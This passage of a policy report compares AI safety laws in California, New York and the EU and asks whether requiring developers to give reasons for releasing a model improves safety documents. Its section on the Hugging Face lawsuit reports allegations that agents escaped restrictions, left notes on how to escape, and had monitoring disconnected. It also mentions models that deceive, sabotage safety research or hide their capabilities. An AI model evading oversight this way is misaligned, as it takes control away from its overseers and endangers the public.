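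An earlier version of the bill was considerably stricter. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some incident categories to those that cause actual harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

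### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes duties similar to California's, including publishing a safety framework, on mostly the same companies. These companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CalMatters describes Illinois' law, SB 315, as similar to California's. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California's legislators removed from their bill.

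An auditor can check whether a developer's staff followed its framework, which the public can't do by reading the framework. California doesn't require such audits but has begun to prepare for them. AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. It doesn't require developers to write anything, but it could affect how much weight a court gives to an audit that a developer commissions voluntarily under SB 813.

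### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places two layers of duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and show it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy on complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

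Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models (including by attacking them as an adversary would), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Article 55 is short and general, so the EU has published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. Its safety chapter calls for two main documents. The Framework is company-wide and explains how the developer assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The Model Report covers one model, and the developer normally gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include the developer's reasons for proceeding. The AI Office gets far more detail than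 the public, which may see only a summary.

A company that does not sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with tens of billions in revenue, 3% is many hundreds of times California's maximum fine for one violation.

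### Does any law require a safety case?

None of these laws requires a full safety case for an AI model, and SB 53 falls furthest short. Of the twelve parts in Heron's safety case, it requires developers to publish only a rough description of the system and its uses, the few hazards the statute specifies, and a summary of the evidence. Developers don't have to state a top claim, list their assumptions, answer objections or name the person who accepted the remaining risk. They must describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities but don't have to set an acceptance criterion.

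California could enforce safety cases indirectly. If OpenAI put its promise of a safety case for each major training run into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it would break the law by failing to write one. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave such promises out of its framework and make them elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

The European Model Report is much closer to a safety case because the developer has to justify its decision as well as describe the tests.

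Rules for self-driving vehicles come closer still. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a manufacturer to convince an approval authority that the vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks in the conditions it is designed for. The manufacturer documents the hazards, how the design deals with them, and the supporting tests, and the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that explicitly called for a safety case from manufacturers. These regulators have an easier task than Heron's would, because a manufacturer can list the roads, speeds and weather in which a driverless taxi will operate.

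| Document and law | Who must write it | What it covers | Who sees it | What the developer can keep back | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The whole company | The public | Trade secrets, security details and similar material, with an explanation | $1 million per violation |
| Transparency report, SB 53 | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | One model | The public | The same, and any detail that a summary doesn't need | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
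| Internal-use summary, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Risks from models used inside the company | The Office of Emergency Services | Any detail that a summary doesn't need | $1 million per violation |
| Incident report, SB 53 | All frontier developers | One incident | The Office of Emergency Services, which can pass it to other officials | Everything beyond a short, plain statement of what happened and why it qualifies | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
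| Safety framework, RAISE Act | Large developers | The whole company | The public | Trade secrets and similar material | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Technical documentation, EU Article 53 | Most providers of general-purpose models | One model | EU and national authorities, on request | Little from the authorities, which must keep it confidential | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Framework and Model Report, EU code for Article 55 | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | The whole company; one model | The AI Office; at most a summary for the public | Sensitive details, in the public summary | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the act |

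### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 was about what a sentence in OpenAI's safety framework meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

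OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had explained that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently over long periods.

If the framework always meant this, OpenAI did nothing wrong. If the safety report changed the framework's meaning, OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. Good faith may not be a defense, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a developer says about its framework, not whether it follows the framework. But a court would first have to decide what an ambiguous sentence required, and only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can seek a penalty.

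The dispute shows why a framework needs precise wording if the law is going to rely on it. An engineer who is unsure what "high cyber risk" means in a manual can ask a colleague, but a state enforcing the manual has to prove what the phrase meant on the day of the release.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

State officials have relied mostly on older, broader laws. In August 2026 a group of attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026) quoted press reports of earlier warning signs. According to those reports, an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's restrictions, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. People familiar with the company's training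 said its tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53, possibly because the older laws fit the facts better. Bonta alleges that OpenAI reassured the public about its monitoring and its sealed test environments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so he doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that the attack met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

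According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the other alleged incidents, since most losses of control during testing injure nobody. Even if it had reported them, the reports would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

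The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the general picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

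Bonta is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements or the customers who received them. The court orders he is seeking probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because the orders could change how it tests models and make it give up profits.

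Private groups are using the same law. In November four non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, relies heavily in its opening pages on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers. One quotation comes from a document that Anthropic filed with the federal securities regulator on 10 November, before a planned sale of shares. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company selling shares has to tell investors about its main risks, so Anthropic had little choice about including a warning like this.

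### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked California to require

On 18 September, after the agents' attacks became public, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26. It asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, covering on-site auditors, outside checks of the documents developers file, emergency shutdowns, and a broader definition of reportable incidents. The order did not impose any of these measures on developers, but it did speed up two existing laws (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). The state must now publish its criteria for SB 813's auditors by 1 May 2027, ahead of the law's deadline of January 2028, and finish the main work on the AB 1405 registry by 1 December 2027.

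The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI sent in October. Anthropic wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, including dangers from internal models substantially more capable than the public ones. Independent evaluators with access to the strongest models and to internal information would check the developers' safety claims, and the results would be published. A state-managed fund would pay the evaluators so that they don't depend on the company they are judging.

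These proposals resemble the requirements in Anthropic's own policy, so they should mean less extra work for Anthropic than for a competitor that writes less. They would still fix two weaknesses in SB 53. The public would learn about risks from internal models that are now reported only to the Office of Emergency Services, and someone outside the company would check whether its claims were true.

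OpenAI supports independent evaluation too but would split it into two jobs. A yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its published rules and the law. Whenever serious risks arise in training, testing or internal use, separate technical reviews would examine the evidence that a model is safe and whether the safeguards work. This division is sensible, since an auditor could settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and leave a technical reviewer to judge whether ten attempts were enough.

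The two companies disagree more about who should be able to stop a model. Anthropic would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent evaluator confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. It argues that no single switch works for every system. Depending on the problem, staff might need to stop a training run, isolate one agent or cut off its network access. A developer may also be unable to switch off copies of a published model running on other people's computers.

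Anthropic's version would give companies a strong practical reason to write something like a safety case. A company opposing a suspension would have to persuade a judge, probably within days, that its model was safe enough to keep running. That would be much easier if the company had already written the argument down.

### The November recommendations

Newsom released his expert panel's recommendations on 18 November. They would restore much of what legislators had taken out of SB 53 and add much more. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing and verification during training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency.

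Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists several changes that would directly affect the written record. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. They would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. A contractor who ran Heron's exercises could then report that ten attempts were too few, if the law covered that danger.

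The shorter deadline would inform the state sooner, but a report written after two days will contain less than one written after two weeks. SB 53 already allows developers to amend a report when they learn more. A 48-hour rule would probably work best if it required a follow-up, because a company that has filed a brief first notice has little incentive to volunteer a longer one.

The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations assessing OpenAI from the inside, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them. An auditor that doesn't depend on the developer for its next job can more easily report that Heron's testers gave up too early. But the state would need enough qualified auditors to assign, and the people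 who understand these models best often work for the companies that build them.

Legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's support removes one obstacle, since he vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism. But he has less than two months left in office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign whatever passes.

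### Federal law and the states

A federal law could replace much of this state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to pre-empt, or override, state laws, according to the California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but overriding a state statute would take an act of Congress or a favourable court ruling. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, which Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called essentially a wish list for a bill that a divided Congress had not produced.

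Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill, and a bill in the Senate would impose a duty of care on AI developers. A duty of care concerns a company's conduct more than its writing, but a court deciding whether a developer had been careful would want to read its safety documents. When Newsom released his panel's recommendations in November, he was still complaining that Washington had left AI regulation to the companies.

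SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's, as long as the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would also violate SB 53.

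## What does a duty to give reasons add to a duty to disclose?

Suppose one law requires Heron's developer to publish its test results, and a second requires it to explain why those results justify selling access. The developer can obey the first by reporting that Heron failed all 30 exercises, with ten attempts at each. The second requires it to add an explanation such as "Heron must not raise an untrained person to the level of a trained beginner. Trained beginners solve 12 of these exercises on average, and Heron solved none."

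The explanation is only two sentences longer, but it gives a reader much more to dispute. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of solving a particular exercise on each try. There is about an 82% chance that it fails ten times in a row, so the testers would probably record a failure. A criminal who lets it try a hundred times has an 87% chance of at least one success. The developer therefore has to say why ten failures are good evidence of what Heron can't do, or admit that it doesn't know.

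Nine of the 12 company policies that METR compared set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A threshold gives part of a reason, because readers can see from it which score would have been too high. But they can't learn from it why the test used can show which side of the threshold the model is on.

### What a reason commits its giver to

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analysed reason-giving in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and later in *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009). He observed that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the developer releases Heron because the model failed every exercise in ten attempts, the developer is relying on a rule that any model with that result is safe enough to release. If its next model gets the same result, the developer has to release that one too, or say what is different about it.

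Schauer thought this commitment was real but not absolute. The developer can point to a relevant difference or admit that its earlier reason was wrong, but it has to do one or the other openly. A company that published only a score doesn't have to do either. NASA's reviewers could relax their standard for foam loss from flight to flight partly because nobody made them reconcile each decision with the previous one.

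The commitment is also risky, because anyone who gives a reason is making a promise about cases they haven't seen yet. Schauer pointed out that the law often avoids this. American juries usually give a verdict without explaining it, and trial judges often rule on an objection in one word. AI developers have more cause to be cautious than most, because their next model may differ from the last in ways nobody predicted. A developer can protect itself by giving a narrower reason that applies only to models with Heron's tools and filters. But if the reason is so narrow that it applies only to Heron, it merely restates the developer's decision.

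### How courts use the reasons of public bodies

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. A utility company's managers had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising, and the commission would not let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. The commission said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Court disagreed about those decisions. The commission's lawyers also argued that the commission's experience of such purchases justified the order. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the commission had not relied on it when it made the decision.

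The commission reconsidered, gave its experience as the reason and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in 1947. A duty to give reasons can therefore leave the outcome unchanged. The rule prevents lawyers from supplying a better reason afterwards. If the rule applied to Heron's developer, and the developer had justified the release by the test scores alone, it couldn't later defend the release by pointing to its monitoring.

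Courts also check whether the reason fits the facts. In 1981 the American road-safety regulator scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to use detachable automatic belts, and the regulator doubted that enough people would leave them attached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this doubt didn't explain why the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court sent the question back without deciding whether airbags were worth the money, and in 1984 the government adopted a new rule that phased in automatic protection. A court reviewing Heron's release in this way would ask why the developer never considered a hundred attempts.

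Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes a similar duty on EU institutions, which must state the reasons for their legal acts. EU judges first ask whether the institution explained its decision clearly enough for the people affected to understand it and for a court to review it. They consider separately whether the reasons are correct. If the explanation is inadequate, they can annul the decision even if the institution had good reasons, and the institution generally can't fix the omission by explaining itself for the first time in court.

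A duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US government said that it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found that the evidence didn't match this explanation and sent the decision back. The challengers had obtained internal documents, which courts seldom allow in such cases, and without them the Court might well have accepted the official reason.

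### When the duty falls on a company

No court will cancel a private developer's release because the developer gave a poor reason for it. The developer can also change its reason later. In a negligence suit, the jury asks whether a reasonable company would have released Heron, and the developer can usually defend itself with arguments that nobody there had thought of at the time. The water company's lawyers can embarrass the developer by comparing the two explanations, but no rule like the one in *Chenery* bars the new one.

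A more basic difference is that a public agency acts under a statute, which a judge can use to decide which reasons are relevant. The road-safety regulator had to justify its decision in terms of road safety. A company may release a model because it needs the revenue, which is generally a lawful reason. If a law only required Heron's developer to "give reasons", the developer might give that one. To be useful, the duty has to specify what the reasons must show, such as that the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone has to be able to reject reasons that don't show it.

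The commitment that Schauer described remains even without a court. If staff, competitors and journalists can read a company's earlier reasons, they can make it awkward for the company to contradict them, though they can't force it to be consistent.

### Europe's "reasons for proceeding"

The nearest rule for AI is in the EU's voluntary code. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a measure called "Reasons for proceeding", which lists three things that belong in a developer's Model Report:

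- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how the company made the decision to proceed, including whether outsiders and independent evaluators influenced it.

The code comes closest to Heron's problem in its safety margin requirement. The developer has to allow for uncertainty in its tests, including, in one of the code's examples, a test that fails to bring out everything the model can do. Elsewhere in the report, the developer must describe how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, compare the scores with human ones where that makes sense, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant test. A developer that signed the code would therefore have to address the tester's worry even if she had never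 sent her email.

The second item works like the list of events that would end a safety case. If one of the conditions comes true, the developer has to update the report. Near misses and new findings that cast doubt on the original tests can also require an update. For its most capable models, the developer normally has to give the AI Office a new version every six months, even if none of this happens.

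The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days for the full report. The extension doesn't cover the developer's reasons for proceeding, which are due without delay, so the drafters seem to have regarded them as urgent. The public is entitled to much less. When the code calls for a public summary, it must include high-level descriptions of the risk results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the reasons.

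So almost everything depends on the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand more information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, have it withdrawn. If the Commission fined Heron's developer, Article 296 would require the Commission to give its reasons, which the EU's court could review. But the AI Office may not have enough people to read developers' reasons closely. In a statement reproduced with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had expected only five to 15 companies to have these duties. Even so, they supported a call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and said its people constantly faced urgent deadlines.

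OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification may stop holding, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". The framework is a little less definite than the code about updates. Every six months, OpenAI will "determine whether" to update the report on its most capable models.

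The framework also contains an example of a published reason that limits what its author can later argue. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use. It would therefore find it hard to justify a release mainly on the grounds that the model did not show an ability in one round of tests. Heron's developer has made no such statement, so it could still offer that justification.

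### Two answers for Heron

Here are two invented sets of answers to the code's three questions. In the second, the developer used the two weeks before launch to run more attempts at some of the exercises.

| What the code asks for | Bare answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why the risk is acceptable | Heron's cyber capabilities are below our threshold. After applying an appropriate safety margin, we consider the risk acceptable. | Trained beginners solve 12 of the 30 exercises. Heron solved none in ten attempts at each. A tester thought ten too few, so we ran a hundred attempts at the six easiest. Heron solved one of them, twice. We count all six as solved, which is half the beginners' score. |
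| When the justification would fail | A significant change in Heron's capabilities or use could affect our conclusion. | If a new tool or technique lets Heron solve more than six exercises; if we learn that an untrained person has used it in a break-in; in any case after one year. |
| How the company decided | Senior leaders approved the release after a thorough review that considered external input. | The head of research approved it. The tester and the outside evaluator both wanted a hundred attempts at all 30 exercises. We declined because it would have delayed the launch by five weeks. |

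Every sentence of the bare answer would still work if "Heron" were replaced with another model's name, so none of them gives a reason for releasing Heron in particular. The answer probably also fails the code's requirement for a "detailed" justification, though that is for the AI Office to decide. Developers can easily find such wording. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, lists steps that include comparing results with risk tiers and applying safety margins. That is the right level of detail for a company-wide framework, but someone who read only those steps in a Model Report would learn nothing about the model.

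The adequate answer isn't necessarily convincing. Heron still had only ten attempts at each of the other 24 exercises, and if it could solve six of them with a hundred attempts at each, it would match the trained beginners. A reader may also think five weeks is a poor excuse for not finding out. But the reader can make these objections from the answer alone, without access to the model. The developer has also committed itself to a method. If it gives the next model only ten attempts at everything, the AI Office can ask why it thought a hundred were worth running last time.

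A lawyer would most want to remove the last sentence of the adequate answer, because in an American lawsuit the water company could ask for the developer's copy of the report.

### Does having to explain improve the decision?

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this question in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that expecting to justify a judgement makes people think more carefully only under fairly specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it to someone, and they must not know what that person wants to hear. The person must also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached the judgement than about the result.

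The effect of having to give reasons depends heavily on when people learn they must give them. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the suspect was guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify themselves gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People avoided this mistake if they learned before reading that they would have to explain their judgement, but not if they learned it afterwards. Other studies found that people who have already committed to a position use the explanation to defend it, and that people who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it.

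Extra thought doesn't always help either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by irrelevant information, apparently because they tried to use everything they had.

By these standards the EU's code gets several things right. The AI Office has a legitimate reason to ask, should care about accuracy, and receives an account of how the company decided. The code's weakness is timing. Signatories must settle in their framework how they will judge whether risks are acceptable, but a developer can still write the justification for a particular model in the last week before release, after it has promised customers a date. By then the people writing it are like people who learned too late that they would have to explain themselves. Heron's testers would probably have benefited more from being told before the first exercise that they would have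 to justify the number of attempts to an outside expert.

These were mostly laboratory experiments in which individuals made one quick judgement with little at stake. A team that writes for a regulator over several months may behave differently, partly because having lawyers read the drafts gives it another reason to be defensive.

### What British companies wrote when they had to explain

Better evidence about what companies write comes from corporate governance, a field far from AI. Under a system known as "comply or explain", companies listed in London have had to follow a code on how to run their boards since the 1990s, or explain why they don't. One provision calls for an independent director to whom shareholders and others can take their concerns. The financial regulator's listing rules require the explanation, but shareholders, rather than any authority, decide whether it is good enough.

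Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and checked compliance with eight provisions of the corporate governance code. Companies complied in 84.7% of the 10,288 instances and departed from the code in the other 1,576. In 17% of the departures, they gave no explanation, although the code required one. Most of the explanations given were too general to be of much use. The researchers estimate that, for most provisions, out of every ten departures, two came with no explanation, six with an unconvincing one and two with a genuine one.

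They counted an explanation as specific if it mentioned something verifiable about the company's own circumstances. BBA, an engineering group, passed this test in 1998 by explaining that it hadn't appointed a senior independent director because three of its non-executive directors had joined in the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters failed in 1999 by saying that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present". The researchers acknowledge that their count of good explanations is generous, because they didn't judge whether specific explanations made business sense.

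Most companies gave the same poor explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. If shareholders pressed them at all, it was to comply rather than to explain better. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and said little about why. Its shareholders apparently didn't mind until 2004, when it took over a rival and issued its first profit warning. They then pushed for independent directors.

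The shareholders may have been ignoring useful information. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned 5% a year more than shares in those that gave general explanations or none. The gap rose above 12% after the researchers adjusted for company size and for how highly the market valued each company's assets. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't adjusted for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and because six years around a stock market crash is a short and unusual period. When Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) published the study in a journal, they still reported that companies often gave standard explanations and that there were problems with enforcement.

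Later research found little progress. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compared large companies' reports from 2004/5 and 2011/12. The average explanation grew from 74 words to 87, but the share of companies that didn't give a specific explanation rose from 55% to 60%. About a quarter gave an inadequate explanation or none. No auditor raised a problem in either period, but auditors had to check only whether companies disclosed departures from nine provisions and didn't have to review the explanations.

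Other assessments were less severe. According to *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the code, informally reviewed some 60 annual reports and found that explanations were "sometimes rather perfunctory", but only in a minority of cases. The paper also cites a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton, in which two-thirds of the companies that didn't comply explained themselves in meaningful detail. The academics looked for facts specific to the company, which is a stricter test than detail and a better one for a safety document.

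A company can also avoid explaining by claiming full compliance. According to HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021), the Financial Reporting Council found that an unexpectedly high number of companies made this claim but couldn't demonstrate it in their reports.

The EU's code for AI leaves developers less room to avoid giving reasons, because a signatory owes them for every model the code covers, not only when it breaks a rule. The code does set lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and doesn't require a public summary for it. The developer has to justify that claim too, but a busy one would be tempted to make it. The British experience also suggests that the AI Office should answer in writing when it rejects a reason. Shareholders rarely did, and companies that got away with an empty explanation one year had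 no incentive to write a better one the next.

### The American constitutional limit

An American legislature that copied the EU's rule would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial", so the requirement only had to be reasonably related to the state's aim of preventing deception.

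When a law compels an opinion, courts usually apply a much stricter test. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.

The outcome of *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) depended on this distinction. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on how they dealt with such posts. The trial judge accepted California's argument that it was only asking companies to describe their existing policies. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, holding that a company which has to say what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a controversial subject. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

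A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California requirement that was closer to a safety case. Online businesses would have had to assess the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce it. They would have given these assessments to the attorney general only on request, and the assessments would have stayed confidential. The court thought the First Amendment applied anyway, so a state can't avoid the problem simply by keeping developers' reasons out of public view.

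A law that compels statements about disputed science may also fail in court. In 2023 the court rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because experts disagreed about whether it causes cancer. "Heron failed every exercise in ten attempts" is a fact, whereas "The remaining risk is acceptable" is an opinion on a question that experts dispute.

These rulings don't settle the matter for AI. Defining hate speech is politically contentious in a way that reporting the number of attempts at a hacking exercise is not. American law also requires companies in other fields to argue for their products. A drug company must persuade a regulator that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, and few people would call that requirement a violation of free speech. A state that required a safety case before release could say it was doing the same thing. Developers would reply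 that language models, unlike drugs, produce speech.

In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued, among other things, that the law compels speech. AB 2013 asks for much less than a duty to give reasons would, since it mostly requires facts, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted work. If a court accepted xAI's argument, a duty to give reasons would have little chance of surviving a similar challenge. Such a duty could fail even if the court rejected the argument, because it would require developers to state opinions as well as facts.

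A cautious legislature could instead require developers to disclose the facts on which a reason depends. Heron's developer would have to state how many attempts its testers made, what limit it had set and when, who approved the release, and whether anyone involved had objected in writing. These facts about what the company did make up most of the adequate answer, but readers would still have to work out for themselves why six exercises out of 30 was safe enough.

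## Does disclosure make safety documents more informative or more guarded?

If a law makes the report by Heron's tester public, both outside experts and the water company's lawyers can read it. She will check her counts and make sure her exercises were realistic, because an expert might rerun them. But she may leave out her opinion that ten attempts were too few, because the lawyers might see it.

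### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

Researchers have measured both effects at the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. A month later the Fed agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay, although Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

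Researchers could therefore compare what members said in private with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read it. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked at how members responded to the interest rates Greenspan proposed between 1989 and 1997. After the change, members were less likely to say they disagreed with him.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found a benefit as well. For *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, they used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings into 40 topics. They compared new members with experienced ones, because newcomers have reputations to build and should care more about being overheard. This comparison also helps rule out other changes in those years as explanations, as long as they affected both groups equally. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members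 prepare, newcomers began to cite more figures and cover more topics. In the later policy discussion, they engaged less in back-and-forth with other members.

To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how often colleagues took up the topics a member had raised. The newcomers became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss of open debate.

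Most of a safety case is prepared text, so publication might well improve it. A written dissent is more like the second half of a Fed meeting, and publication could do it more harm. But Fed members risked embarrassment rather than a lawsuit, and their transcripts weren't published for five years. Heron's one-year safety case would be long out of date by then. The Fed's staff also transcribed everything, so researchers could see when a member went quiet. A developer chooses what goes into its safety report, and readers can't see what it left out.

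### Pollution plans that stayed at the factory

Requiring companies to write a document can be useful even if the public never reads it. In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for using or releasing less. The laws set no target for the reductions. In Massachusetts and New Jersey, for instance, the full plan stays at the factory, where inspectors can read it, and the state receives a summary.

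Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without a planning requirement. Releases fell by roughly 30% more where plants had to plan. For example, if plants elsewhere cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 80, similar plants that had to plan would have cut theirs to about 56. The effect lasted around six years and then faded, perhaps because the plants had already made the easy reductions or because planning had become routine.

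This is some of the best evidence that requiring companies to write about safety can change what they do. But the factories reported their own releases, and the states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways that mattered. The factories also had a financial reason to change, because wasting less solvent saves money, whereas Heron's developer spends money and time on every extra attempt. Nobody has a measure of danger from AI models comparable to tonnes of solvent, so a similar study of AI laws would be hard to do.

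The factories' summaries did not have to include the whole argument, because an inspector could ask for the plan. Under SB 53, however, the state gets a summary of a developer's assessment of its internal models but has no routine right to read the assessment itself.
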